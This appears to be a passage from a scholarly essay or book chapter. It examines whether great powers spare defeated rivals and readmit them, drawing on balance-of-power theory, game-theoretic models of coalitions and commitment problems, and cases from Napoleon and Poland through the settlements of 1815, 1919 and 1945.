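Qin could be an exception. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) examines that possibility through eight case studies from outside modern Europe. They cover the Assyrian Middle East, Greece and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before and after European contact, and early modern East Asia. The studies test the theory that states usually balance against a threat of domination, and that systems with two or more leading powers are therefore more common than systems with one.

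The editors concluded that many standard beliefs about balancing fail when tested against cases from outside Europe. They chose those cases because scholars had developed the theory to explain modern European history, so its success there could not show that it worked elsewhere. Political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui's chapter on China is titled "The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System".

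However, one state can dominate a system without eliminating the others. Kaufman and colleagues treated hierarchy as a matter of degree, from complete anarchy through hegemony to empire. Korea and Japan, for example, remained separate states for centuries beside a much stronger China. A system dominated by one member can therefore still be stable in the sense used by the five-actor rule. The eight cases are stronger evidence against the belief that states reliably balance than against the belief that they can survive.

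*Intervention and Peace*, by the economists Levine and Modica (2017), gives a rough count for the more extreme outcome, in which one state rules a whole region.

| Region | Period | Share of years under one ruling state |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2,234 years from 221 BCE | about 72% |
| Egypt | 2686 to 1069 BCE | 87% |
| Persia | 550 BCE to 651 CE | 84% |

The starting dates inflate these figures. The Chinese count begins in the year Qin completed its conquests, so it leaves out the period when the rival states coexisted. If it began in 770 BCE, when the Zhou kings were losing control over their vassals, the share would fall to about 58%. The Persian count similarly runs from the rise of one empire to the fall of another. Even so, one-state rule has been too common to treat as a rare accident.

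Levine and Modica explained it with a model in which two societies fight over a region without serious geographical barriers. The region is divided into units of land, and at most one unit can change hands in each period. A society's power depends on how much land it holds and how effectively it uses that land, and the more powerful society is more likely to gain the next unit. Levine and Modica pointed out that this resembles Lanchester's reasoning with luck added. Early victories make later ones easier until one society holds the whole region. Rebels can break up such an empire, but if their chance of success is small enough, one society rules the region nearly all the time, usually the one that uses its land more effectively.

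The basic model has only two societies, so it offers little evidence about how five would behave. But it gives a reason to doubt that a balance restores itself, because in the model a balance is only temporary, between one empire and the next, unless something keeps interfering with the winner's advance.

### The coalitions that stopped a conqueror

Defenders of balance-of-power theory can reply that no state has ruled Europe since the fall of the western Roman Empire. Coalitions blocked Louis XIV of France, Napoleon, and Germany in both world wars. The theory's core claim, as Jack Levy formulated it and Kaufman and colleagues adopted it, is that hegemonies do not form because the other leading states respond to the threat of one. Europe fits that claim even though its coalitions were often late and quarrelsome, because they only had to act before the conqueror had finished.

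Britain was at war with Napoleon for most of the Napoleonic Wars, but on land he could usually deal with one or two great powers while the others waited or recovered. In October 1805 he surrounded an Austrian army at Ulm and forced it to surrender before the main Russian army could join it. He then beat the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz, Prussia in 1806, Russia in 1807 and Austria again in 1809.

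In 1813 Russia, Prussia, Austria and Sweden at last fought Napoleon together. Their commanders agreed to retreat whenever he advanced in person and to attack his marshals instead, until their armies could converge. At Leipzig in October, more than 300,000 allied troops faced about 200,000 of his, and he lost. Under Lanchester's square law, a 3 to 2 advantage in numbers gives a 9 to 4 advantage in fighting strength. The following March, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia signed the Treaty of Chaumont, in which each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and to make no separate peace. Britain also promised a subsidy of five million pounds. The treaty addressed free-riding by fixing what each ally had to contribute and helping to pay for it.

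Another possible explanation for Europe's record is intervention by outside powers, rather than resistance from the conqueror's neighbours. Levine and Modica used it to explain the two glaring exceptions to their theory, continental Europe and India. A power behind strong natural barriers can support whichever side is losing without much risk of being conquered. In Europe, the Scandinavians did this at first, and Britain later did it for centuries. Levine and Modica cited the Korean War to show how intervention reverses the normal effect of victory. When United Nations forces drove back North Korea in 1950, their success brought China into the war, which ended in stalemate.

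Where a power lies may matter more than how many powers there are. In the spring of 1940 Germany defeated Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and France in less than three months. Britain survived behind the Channel, the Soviet Union had enough territory to absorb enormous losses in 1941, and the United States was out of reach. A fifth power adds much less to a coalition if a conqueror can overrun it in six weeks than if the conqueror cannot reach it. New weapons that cancel the protection of distance or water could therefore weaken a balance without changing any state's share of power.

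Europe's late coalitions also had an advantage over Qin's opponents, because they could include states that the same enemy had already defeated. Napoleon defeated Austria in 1805 and 1809 and Prussia in 1806, took territory from both and forced both to contribute troops to his invasion of Russia in 1812. But he let them keep their own governments and armies, and in 1813 both fought against him at Leipzig. Qin annexed each state it defeated, so none of them could join a later coalition.

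## Why winners would stop short of destroying a rival

Napoleon chose to leave Austria and Prussia in existence, which is the kind of restraint Kaplan's rule 3 requires. But a winner needs a reason to show such restraint, because a beaten rival has land, taxpayers and soldiers that the winner could use, and it may seek revenge if it survives.

### Two reasons to leave something standing

Kaplan argues that winners would stop short of destroying a rival because they may later need it as an ally. Suppose that five powers have 20 units of strength each and that A and B together defeat C. If A and B divide all of C, they have 30 each, while D and E still have 20 each. If A and B later quarrel, A will need both D and E for a majority, because A and either one alone would have exactly half the total. Now suppose that A and B take only 5 units each and leave C with 10. They then have 25 each, and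 any two of C, D and E give A a majority. By taking 5 fewer units, A has three possible pairs of allies instead of one.

But B gets the same wider choice of allies, and B is A's most likely next opponent. A also cannot save C by itself. If A takes 5 of C's units and B takes the other 15, C disappears and B ends up 10 units ahead of A. So the argument works only if both winners look ahead and each expects the other to do so.

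Kaplan left open whether restraint benefits the winner. He wrote that a statesman choosing between limiting his gains and "grabbing as much as he can" ought to ask which course better serves his country's independence or its chance of hegemony, and how far the answer depends on culture rather than strategy. A government that wants hegemony may reasonably reach a different answer from one that wants only to stay independent.

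In Wagner's explanation, winners stop short of destroying a rival because each attacker fears its partner, whether or not they care about future alliances. Suppose A and B have been taking territory from C, so that A now has 48 units, B has 47 and C has 5. A needs slightly more than 2 of C's units for a majority, and B needs slightly more than 3. If A tries to take them, B has to switch sides, because A could otherwise destroy B next. B and C together have 52 units, enough to stop A. If B tries to take them, A has to help C for the same reason. C survives because either attacker could dominate the other by taking C's last units.

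How much the victim keeps in Wagner's game depends on how fast an unopposed attacker can absorb its resources relative to how long states need to redirect their forces. If A and B attack C, and each can absorb 4 units a month but needs a month to redirect its army, B cannot wait until A has 48 units, because A would reach 52 before B was ready. B has to turn on A by the time A reaches 46. A faces the same constraint with B, so C still has at least 8 units when the alliance breaks up.

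Wagner called the exact amount a somewhat artificial product of his assumptions. He put more weight on the general point that victims stay independent partly because states cannot prevent their allies from exploiting a victim's division. He suggested the US-Soviet conflict over the division of Germany as a possible example.

The Treaty of Tilsit of July 1807 is an earlier example. Napoleon took about half of Prussia and, according to the treaty, returned the rest out of regard for Alexander I of Russia. Napoleon wanted an alliance with Alexander, who wanted part of Prussia to remain as a buffer between Russia and the French.

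Distrust between allies can protect a losing state only when the winner has allies. Qin made its final conquests alone, so it had no wary ally to stop it from destroying Han or Zhao.

### Whether the rules contradict one another

The political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that Kaplan's rules conflict. Under rules 1 and 2, a state should gain what it can. Destroying a weak rival is often the largest gain available, but rule 3 forbids it.

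Riker's own theory made it harder to explain why winners would stop short of destroying a rival. He analysed zero-sum contests in which the winners can divide their gains as they like. He argued that well-informed players in such contests form coalitions just large enough to win, because each extra partner would have to receive a share. The winners' gains come from the losers, so if the contest continues, some losers eventually have nothing left to lose and the number of players falls. States that pursue their own gain would therefore wreck the system unless something other than self-interest held them back.

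Waltz sorted Kaplan's six rules into three instructions:

- Gain capabilities as cheaply as possible (rules 1 and 2).
- Protect yourself against others who are doing the same (rules 4 and 5).
- Preserve the number of states that the system needs (rules 3 and 6).

Self-interest explains why states would seek capabilities and guard against one another, but not why a state would preserve rivals just to maintain their number. A state would do that only if it treated the system's needs as its own, and Waltz saw no reason to expect this. Firms do not keep their competitors in business to keep the market competitive. Waltz thought Kaplan had turned a possible outcome of a balance of power into a rule for its members.

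Wagner replied that the trouble came from Riker's use of cooperative game theory, which assumes that coalition partners can enforce their agreements. He did not attribute it to treating international politics as a contest over fixed resources or to ignoring that states play it repeatedly. If A and B could bind themselves to finish with exactly 50 units each, they could safely divide all of C. Without anyone to enforce the bargain, B has to worry that A will take 51.

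Wagner could therefore keep Riker's assumption that states are greedy and still explain why they might spare a victim. This also answers much of Waltz's objection, because C can survive even if no state cares how many there are. Kaplan had asked whether a system of "power-mad" dictatorships would rationally have to adopt the rules of the balance of power. On Wagner's argument, dictators who distrusted one another might well behave as if they had adopted rule 3. But their distrust protects only a state whose resources could decide who dominates, and it gives them no reason to keep the number of states at five or any other figure.

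### How five nearly equal powers become three

Kaplan and colleagues relied on a table game. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin later solved a simpler formal model that is directly relevant to rule 3. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008) is about juntas and ruling circles, where no constitution protects members from one another, but its logic applies to any group whose members cannot make binding promises.

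Each member of the group has a fixed amount of power. Any coalition with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else. The survivors then face the same choice among themselves, and they can break earlier promises. Each member most wants to be in the final group and, among groups that include it, prefers the one in which its share of power is largest.

Suppose the members are nearly but not exactly equal. The result for any number follows from the results for smaller numbers.

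A single member is safe. With two, the slightly stronger one eliminates the other. With three, any two could eliminate the third, but the weaker of those two would then be the next victim, so it refuses to join and all three survive.

A system of four actors does not last, because three of them outweigh the fourth and know that a group of three will hold together. Five actors shrink to three for the same reason. With six, some groups of three slightly outweigh the other three, so six also shrink to three.

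A group of seven is also stable. Three members are no longer a majority, and although four, five or six would be, any group of that size would later shrink to three, so the members who expect to be cast out refuse to join. The same reasoning gives stable groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each size being one more than twice the one before.

Five powers with shares of 22, 21, 20, 19 and 18 would easily meet the condition of rough parity, since the strongest has less than a quarter of the total. Yet the powers with 20, 19 and 18 have 57 between them, so they can eliminate the other two and then rely on mutual suspicion to keep the peace among themselves. They exclude the two strongest because each of them gets a larger share with weaker partners. If the power with 22 could reduce itself to 17 beforehand, it would be among the survivors.

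Exact equality changes the sequence. Two equal members last because neither has more than half. That makes a group of three unstable, since two of its members can safely eliminate the third.

| Starting number | Survivors if nearly equal | Survivors if exactly equal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 |

No two states have exactly the same power, so the column for near-equality is the better guide. But five shrinks in both columns.

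Five powers can last in this model if they are unequal in the right way. Suppose one has 40% of the total and the other four have 15.3%, 15.1%, 14.9% and 14.7%. The next table covers the coalitions large enough to eliminate one of them.

| Possible coalition | Share of power | What would follow | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader and one other | About 55% | The leader destroys its partner | The partner |
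| The leader and two others | About 70% | The leader outweighs both and destroys them | Both partners |
| The leader and three others | About 85% | The three outweigh the leader and destroy it | The leader |
| The four without the leader | 60% | Three of them destroy the fourth | The one with 15.3% |

Every plot fails because someone whose help it needs would later become a victim. This is also true whenever the leader has between a third and a half of all power and the other four are nearly equal. If the leader has less than a third, three of the smaller powers have a majority and can hold together afterwards. In this game, a dominant but not overwhelming power makes its rivals safer than near-equality would. Wagner's game, though different, also favoured inequality.

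In some ways, the model makes eliminating a member easier than it is in international politics. Elimination is immediate, always succeeds and happens without loss to the attackers. In Wagner's game, where a system of five can be stable, conquest takes time and an attacker can change sides before it is finished. A great power with an army and a frontier is also much harder to remove than a member of a junta. But the model also understates the danger to the winners, because they do not take over the victims' strength. If one of the three survivors absorbed most of what the two losers had, it could end up with more than half of the total and destroy its partners.

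If near-equals can eliminate one another quickly and at little loss to themselves, having five of them does not protect any of them. The closer real war comes to these conditions, the more the five-actor rule depends on restraint that the actors have no reason to show.

### When war aims become unlimited

Restraint is harder still when a winner expects the loser to recover. A weakened state may promise to accept the new terms, but it cannot bind itself to keep that promise once it has the power and the motive to break it. A bargain that fails for this reason has a commitment problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war in this way even when both sides know all the facts and would save lives and money by settling.

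In a simplified version, two states divide an income of 1 each year for two years, and the winner of a war takes all the income from then on. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war this year but only a 30% chance next year. Fighting now gives it an expected 1.4 minus the cost of war. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the entire income this year, which is 1. Next year it can expect only 0.3 minus the same cost, because its position will be weaker. Waiting therefore gives it at most 1.3 minus the cost of war, so it prefers to fight now.

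If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50%, it could get as much as 1.5 by waiting, and a bargain would be possible. A larger shift in power prevents one because the rising state cannot concede enough today to make up for what it will be able to demand later.

A winner deciding whether to spare a rival is in a similar position. Its advantage may never be greater than at the moment of victory. If it expects the loser to overtake it, a generous peace only postpones the next war until the winner is in a worse position to fight it.

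Alex Weisiger, in *Logics of War* (2013), used commitment problems to explain why a few wars become far more destructive than the rest. When states fight because they disagree about who is stronger, the fighting gives them the information they lack, and they can usually settle fairly soon. Battles do much less to resolve a fear of the other side's future power. Weisiger also described a version of the commitment problem in which one side concludes that its opponent is aggressive by nature, treats any agreement with the existing government as worthless, and demands complete victory. The Allied demand for Germany's unconditional surrender, which Roosevelt announced at Casablanca in January 1943, fits this description.

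A war can be unlimited in this sense without eliminating the losing state. One of Weisiger's cases is Paraguay's war against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870. The three allies agreed in 1865 to keep fighting until they had removed Paraguay's ruler, Francisco Solano López, and the war killed a very large part of the country's population. Brazil and Argentina took territory but left Paraguay independent, largely because neither wanted the other to control it. The commitment problem explains why the allies fought for so long, and Wagner's mechanism helps explain why they let Paraguay survive as a state.

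Ideology can make aims unlimited by ruling out the loser as a future ally. A government that believes it must eradicate a rival's political system or population gives no weight to the prospect of needing that rival later. Hitler's plans for Poland and the Soviet Union are the extreme case. Kaplan asked whether other states would be wise to combine at once against a revolutionary dictator and punish his country more severely than usual. He also considered that the greater danger might be the spread of the dictator's ideology, which may keep other states from responding as they normally would. If so, punishing his country more severely would do little good, because the sympathisers who prevent other states from acting live in those states.

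But ideological enemies can also cooperate to destroy a third state. Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland between them in September 1939. Germany attacked the Soviet Union less than two years later, which supports Wagner's view that states that partition another have reason to fear each other, but by then Poland had already lost its territory.

Conquest may also make the winner better able to conquer again. James Fearon, in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997), modelled disputes over things that affect states' later strength. His example from international politics is territory, which can increase the military capability of the state that gains it. A state that concedes a little land may therefore lose more than the value of the land, because the next demand becomes harder to refuse.

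How dangerous this is depends on how much of a rival's resources a conqueror can use. If a state uses up 6 units of strength to defeat and hold a rival with 20, it gains strength only if it can use more than 30% of the rival's resources. Guerrilla resistance or a ruined economy might keep the usable share below that level. But conquerors have sometimes taken a large share of an industrial economy's output. From 1941 to 1943, German levies took more than a third of France's yearly output. When a conqueror can take this much, a winner that stops early gives up resources for its next war, and it may fear that a rival will take them instead.

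### Poland

The partitions of Poland are the best-known failure of restraint in the period that Boulding matched to Kaplan's model. They began as a way to keep peace among the great powers. Russia went to war with the Ottoman Empire in 1768 and won so many victories that Austria considered fighting to limit Russia's gains. Frederick II of Prussia preferred that Russia moderate its demands on the Ottomans and that all three powers take compensation from Poland.

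In 1772 Russia took roughly 92,000 square kilometres of Poland-Lithuania with 1.3 million people, Austria 83,000 with about 2.6 million, and Prussia 36,000 with somewhat over half a million. Prussia's share was the smallest, but it joined Brandenburg to East Prussia and gave Frederick control of the trade on the lower Vistula. The three governments bargained over these shares so that none would gain too much on the others, and this concern for the balance among themselves led directly to the dismemberment of a weaker state.

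Poland could not resist partition partly because its army was so small. A settlement of 1717 limited it to 24,000 men, and it often had fewer. Prussia had nearly 200,000 by the time Frederick died in 1786, although Poland had more than twice Prussia's population before the partitions. With so few soldiers, Poland was almost certainly not essential in the formal sense, because it could hardly have turned a losing coalition of great powers into a winning one. Whether it could have become essential is much less clear.

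The Poles tried to close that gap. In 1788 their parliament voted to raise the army to 100,000 men, and in 1791 it adopted a constitution that abolished the liberum veto, the right of a single deputy to block legislation. Russia's weak and manageable neighbour might now become a strong one with lost provinces to recover. Russia invaded in 1792 and took a second share of Poland with Prussia the following year. A national uprising in 1794 failed, and in 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what remained. The second and third partitions therefore look like Powell's commitment problem, since Poland could not credibly promise to leave its neighbours alone once it had regained its strength.

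Kaplan's reason for restraint did not save Poland either. Prussia signed a defensive alliance with Poland in 1790. When Russia invaded two years later, Prussia refused to help, and then joined in the second partition. The Prussian government evidently valued Polish land more than the alliance.

The partitioning powers did distrust one another, and Austria resented receiving nothing in 1793. But their distrust led each to demand a share of Poland instead of protecting it, probably because Poland was too small to upset the balance between them. Suppose the five great powers of the time each had 19% of all power and Poland had 5%. Three of them could divide all of Poland and each still have less than 21%. In the example with shares of 48, 47 and 5, whichever of the two larger powers gains the last 5 dominates. Poland's 5% would not have made any of the partners dominant, so they could take all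 of it without endangering one another.

### How often states have died

In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted a state as dead when it formally lost control of its foreign policy to another state. By this definition, nearly a third of the roughly two hundred states that had existed since 1816 had died by the end of the twentieth century, about three-quarters of them violently. Rule 3 therefore did not hold for states in general.

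Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to lose their independence. Fazal argued that each rival may prefer an independent buffer but fears that the other will seize it first, so both have a reason to strike. The same fear protects the victim in Wagner's game, and the different outcome probably depends on the speed of conquest. A rival has time to aid the victim if the attacker needs years to absorb it, but does better by attacking first if the whole country can be taken in a few weeks. Paraguay survived between Brazil and Argentina, but Poland did not survive between Germany and the Soviet Union.

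Great powers have a much better survival record. The Correlates of War project lists nine states as major powers at some time since 1816: Britain, France, Prussia (later Germany), Austria-Hungary, Russia, Italy, Japan, the United States and China. Only Austria-Hungary has disappeared for good. It broke up along national lines in autumn 1918 as its armies collapsed. Several neighbours took parts of its territory, but no victor annexed all of it.

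Some of this record reflects the survivors' strength rather than their rivals' restraint, because some states were too strong to conquer. A fairer test looks only at great powers that were at their enemies' mercy, as France was in 1814, 1815, 1871 and 1940, and Germany and Japan were in 1945. None of their conquerors annexed the whole country permanently. This supports rule 3 among essential actors, but that is only six cases. In four of them (1814, 1815 and the two in 1945), more than one great power had fought on the winning side, so the victors had reason to be wary of one another. France also owed its recovery after 1940 to Germany's defeat rather than to German moderation.

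Violent state death became rare after 1945, even for small and weak countries. Fazal credited a norm against conquest, which the United States did much to promote and enforce. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, an American-led coalition restored Kuwait's independence within seven months. Nuclear weapons and the falling value of land relative to industry and skills may also have contributed, but their effects are hard to separate from the norm's because all three belong to the same decades. States still attempt conquest despite the norm. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and claimed to annex four of its provinces that September.

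Fazal also found that states that no longer annex their opponents may replace the opponents' governments instead. The defeated country survives, but it may be unable to choose its own allies, so the winner has only partly followed rule 3. Occupied Germany and Japan did not control their own foreign policy in 1945, and the major powers could count them as members of the system again only if the victors later returned that control.

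## How defeated powers return, and what happens when they do not

A defeated state can keep its land, people and government and still be useless as an ally. Its conquerors have then obeyed rule 3, but the other powers have one fewer partner. Kaplan's rule 6 addresses this problem by requiring the powers to readmit the defeated state or, failing that, promote a lesser one.

Five equal powers can form ten winning groups of three. If nobody will ally with E, only four of those groups remain, and each of the other powers belongs to three of them instead of six. Suppose each power has 20 units, and A and B together try to dominate the others. C and D can match them at 40 against 40 but cannot outweigh them without E.

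A feud between two powers does less damage. Germany's annexation of Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871 made a Franco-German alliance very unlikely for forty years. In a system of five equals, such a feud would rule out three of the ten possible groups of three.

Excluded states may also turn to each other. In April 1922 Germany and Soviet Russia, neither of which belonged to the League of Nations, signed a treaty at Rapallo. The German army later trained secretly on Soviet soil with tanks and aircraft that the 1919 peace treaty forbade it to have.

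### How many losses a system can take

Suppose a system fails once it has fewer than five members. A system that starts with five fails at the first permanent loss, and one that starts with seven fails at the third. If each great-power war has a one in four chance of permanently removing one member, the system of five fails, on average, at the fourth war and the system of seven at the twelfth. The extra members only postpone the failure, because the number can never rise without readmission or promotion.

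Readmission makes losses temporary. If one power drops out every 25 years and returns after 5, an average of 0.2 powers (5/25) are missing at any time. If the return takes 50 years, an average of two are missing, and the system needs seven members to keep five available on average. A slow return can therefore leave as many powers missing as frequent defeats do.

Promotion replaces a lost member with a new one. Russia took Sweden's place among the leading powers after defeating it in the war of 1700 to 1721, and Prussia joined them after seizing Silesia from Austria in the 1740s. Neither waited for the other powers to choose it. The historian Paul Schroeder (1986), in *The 19th-Century International System*, noted how quickly Europe accepted the results of the wars that unified Germany and Italy. Prussia, as the core of Germany, rose from last to first among the five great powers in a decade,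 and Italy claimed great-power rank though it was still a second-class state.

Governments have occasionally promoted a state to great-power rank on purpose. At the Yalta conference in February 1945, Roosevelt said that American troops would probably leave Europe within two years. Churchill expected that Britain would then need help to contain Germany, so he pressed for France to have its own occupation zone. Roosevelt had likewise insisted on treating China as a great power, although Japan still occupied much of the country and civil war was close. China received a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council but did not gain a great power's strength from it.

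Promotion also requires lesser states that are large enough to grow, and one state may absorb the others as it rises. According to *Territory and Commitment* (Slantchev, 2005), the Congress of Vienna, which redrew the map of Europe in 1814 and 1815, restored only 38 of more than 350 German states. Prussia annexed several of those 38 in 1866.

### What a defeated power needs in order to return

A defeated power can return only if it keeps enough strength to be a useful ally, accepts the settlement well enough to stop trying to overturn it, and has the trust of at least one other power. These requirements conflict because the army that makes a state a useful ally also enables it to start another war. If the winners disarm the loser for their own safety, it has little to offer a partner and more reason to resent the peace.

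The winners of 1815, 1919 and 1945 handled this conflict differently.

| | France, 1814–1818 | Germany after 1919 | West Germany and Japan after 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Borders of 1790 | Loss of about 13% of its European land and all its colonies | Loss of eastern Germany and of Japan's empire |
| Armed forces | 132,000 men in 1816, slightly more than Prussia had | At most 100,000 men, with no tanks, submarines or air force | None at first; rearmament in the 1950s under American protection |
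| Occupation | 1815 to 1818 | Rhineland only, until 1930 | Until 1952 in Japan and 1955 in West Germany |
| Return | Ally of two former enemies in January 1815; full partner in 1818 | League member from 1926; left in 1933 | American ally from 1952 (Japan); NATO member from 1955 (West Germany) |
| Freedom to change sides | Yes | Yes, but with few willing partners | Very little |

### France, 1814 to 1818

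Some of Napoleon's enemies planned for France's return before they had defeated him. In early 1814 Tsar Alexander I of Russia wanted a Russian general to run the country. Metternich and Castlereagh, the foreign ministers of Austria and Britain, thought any lasting settlement would need France. Slantchev explained that Alexander's demands would have reduced France to a second-rate power and left Austria exposed to Russian pressure. The peace of May 1814 gave France roughly its borders of 1792 and demanded no indemnity.

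A quarrel among the winners then sped up France's readmission. At Vienna, Russia claimed most of Poland and Prussia claimed all of Saxony. On 3 January 1815 Austria and Britain signed a secret treaty with France to resist Prussia's claim. Less than nine months after Napoleon's abdication, France was allied with two states that had just defeated it, and on 12 January it joined the council of five powers that made the main decisions. Kaplan's reason for restraint applied here, because Austria and Britain needed a third partner and had one because they had not destroyed France.

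Napoleon's return in March 1815 tested the arrangement. After Waterloo, Prussia tried to detach Alsace and Lorraine from France. The Duke of Wellington argued that if France lost too much, the peace would last only until France had a chance to win the land back. The second peace, of 20 November 1815, was harsher than the first but left France a great power. It cut France back to its 1790 borders and imposed an indemnity of 700 million francs and an army of occupation.

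On the same day, the four victors renewed their alliance against French aggression. At the Congress of Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818, they agreed to withdraw the occupying army ahead of schedule and brought France into a five-power alliance. They also renewed the four-power alliance and told the French government in confidence that they had done so. The victors could readmit France before they fully trusted it because they still had an alliance against it.

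The winners of 1814 came close to fighting one another within a year, and in the treaty of January 1815 two of them turned to the loser for help. Slantchev used this treaty to answer the political scientist Robert Jervis, who had argued that the winners of a war against a would-be hegemon form unusually close bonds and do not regard the loser as a normal state.

By the 1830s France was helping to enforce the settlement. When Belgium revolted against Dutch rule in 1830, a French warning helped deter Prussia from intervening for the Dutch. French troops drove a Dutch army out of Belgium in August 1831. France asked for a small border change but dropped the request when Britain objected. The following year the French army attacked the Dutch again while the British navy blockaded their ports.

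France lost its place again in 1840, when it backed the ruler of Egypt against the Ottoman sultan. The other four powers revived their alliance and imposed terms without France. France mobilised nearly half a million men but backed down, and it rejoined the others in July 1841 after about a year of exclusion.

### Germany after 1919

Germany had no part in negotiating the Treaty of Versailles, which it signed on 28 June 1919. In 1921 the victors set reparations at 132 billion gold marks. The treaty removed most of Germany's army but left the country with its industry and a larger population than France's. Germany was therefore too weak to be a useful ally immediately, but strong enough to become dangerous if it rearmed.

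Of the eight great powers of 1914, Austria-Hungary had disappeared by 1920, the victors were keeping Germany and Soviet Russia out of the League, and the United States Senate had rejected the Treaty of Versailles. Only Britain, France, Italy and Japan sat as permanent members on the League's council, so although seven of the eight powers had survived, fewer than five were available as partners.

Rule 6 assumes that governments value a former enemy as a future counterweight. President Woodrow Wilson, who had great influence over the peace, disliked that way of thinking and hoped the League would provide a better order. Campbell and Burns, in *Balance of Power*, described his hostility to the balance of power as intense and widely shared by Americans of his day.

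Slantchev suggested, using Versailles as an example, that failing to assimilate the loser may be enough to make it seek revenge. The treaty cannot be the whole explanation, because the victors later partly readmitted Germany. Under the Locarno agreements of 1925, Germany accepted its borders with France and Belgium, though not those with Poland and Czechoslovakia, and it joined the League of Nations' council the following year. Foreign troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years early, and a conference at Lausanne in 1932 all but ended reparations. Hitler came to power after these concessions, during an economic depression, and took Germany out of the League in October 1933.

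A comparison with 1815 also suggests that the victors of 1919 did too little to enforce their terms. After Waterloo, France faced an alliance of four great powers. In 1919 Britain and the United States promised to defend France against a German attack, but the Senate never approved the American promise and the British one lapsed with it. The settlement therefore left Germany dissatisfied without reliably deterring it.

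### Germany and Japan after 1945

After the Second World War, the United States readmitted Japan and most of Germany as members of its own alliance system. Japan regained its independence in April 1952, when a security treaty keeping American forces in the country took effect. West Germany joined NATO in May 1955. It raised a large army, but placed its combat forces under NATO command and promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. East Germany joined the Soviet alliance.

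West Germany and Japan regained economic strength and accepted the settlement, and by the end of the 1960s they had the largest market economies after the United States. But they could not act as independent balancers. West Germany could hardly have joined the Soviet Union against the United States in the way that France joined Austria and Britain against Prussia in 1815.

In March 1952 Stalin proposed a united Germany that would have its own army but join no alliance against its former enemies. He offered Germany survival, and even strength, without readmission. The Western powers and the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, doubted that the offer was sincere and preferred to tie West Germany to the West.

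Readmission of this kind can even undo rough parity. Suppose five powers have shares of 30, 25, 15, 15 and 15. If two of the smaller ones attach themselves permanently to the power with 30, their bloc's 60 outweighs the other two powers' combined 40. All five survive, but only three still make decisions independently. Kaplan would have classed this with his two-bloc systems, to which the minimum of five does not apply.

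### Why winners settle for less

G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) explains why the strongest winner of a major war may limit its own power. Its lead is large but temporary. It can dominate the others, withdraw, or use its advantage to build an order that will still suit it once the lead has shrunk. Such an order needs the consent of weaker states, which fear that the leader will dominate or abandon them. The winner therefore binds itself through institutions that restrict how it uses its power and give the others a regular say. In return, they accept rules that the winner largely sets. Ikenberry compared the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 and found this bargain most developed after 1945. He argued that democracies can make such promises more credible because outsiders can observe and influence their decisions.

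His theory helps explain why West Germany accepted an army under NATO command, but it explains the timing less well. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a plan to strip Germany of much of its heavy industry. American policy turned decisively toward rebuilding in 1947, as the quarrel with the Soviet Union deepened, and policy toward Japan soon followed. In both 1815 and 1947, the loser's position improved when some winners wanted its help against another. In 1919 no winner needed Germany's help against another. Three cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that defeated powers return fastest when the winners quarrel with each other.

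Slantchev explains the 1815 settlement by the way it divided territory. He called it self-enforcing, meaning that each power upheld it out of self-interest, given how it expected the others to react. Britain and Russia, which could have upset the settlement, had obtained most of what they wanted. France and Prussia wanted changes, but almost any change would have harmed enough other powers to provoke resistance. An enlarged Netherlands, Prussian territory on the Rhine, a neutral Switzerland and a stronger Sardinia surrounded France, so it could not expand without affecting the interests of at least one great power.

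On this account, the powers did not need a binding institution. A British memorandum at Aix-la-Chapelle stated that the treaties obliged no state to act against a violator. The powers with the most at stake enforced them, as in Belgium.

Lenient terms are not enough on their own to bring peace. The victors also readmitted France quickly after the Peace of Utrecht in 1713, but great powers fought one another 20 times between 1715 and 1814, according to a count by the political scientist Kalevi Holsti that Slantchev cited. In the same count, they fought only once during the decades of cooperation after 1815, in the Crimean War. The great powers mostly survived the fighting that followed Utrecht.

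### Schroeder's objection

In *The transformation of European politics, 1763-1848* (1994), Schroeder argued that the order of 1815 rested on a balance of "rights, security, and satisfactions" rather than a balance of power. He wrote that governments had abandoned the competitive balancing of the eighteenth century, and that the new balance was based on a general agreement about what peace required. In his chapter *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914*, he wrote that long wars had taught governments that conquest could not make them secure. They usually restrained an offender by "grouping", which meant drawing it into a conference and pressing it to respect the treaties. In 1840, for example, Austria and Prussia helped France back down with honour.

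Troop numbers support his doubts about balancing. Slantchev's figures for 1816 are 800,000 men for Russia, 255,000 for Britain, 220,000 for Austria, 132,000 for France and 130,000 for Prussia, which gives Russia 52% of the total. Troop numbers are a crude measure of power, since many of Russia's soldiers were poorly prepared and Britain's main strength was its navy, but these figures make it hard to treat the five as near-equals. Gruner (1992) defended the older view, describing the settlement as a reformed balance among several powers of different sizes, with built-in checks.

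Slantchev agreed with Schroeder that balancing could not explain the peace, but he rejected the claim that governments had changed what they wanted. In 1815 Russia took its share of Poland by right of conquest, and Prussia still wanted Saxony and Alsace-Lorraine. He also asked why statesmen would return to war so readily after 1853 if they had adopted new norms. In his 1986 article, Schroeder had put less weight on good intentions, arguing that statesmen had also longed for peace after earlier wars and that the system itself had changed. He pointed out that the revolutions of 1848 to 1850 destroyed much of the old conservative spirit without causing a war between great powers or moving any international border.

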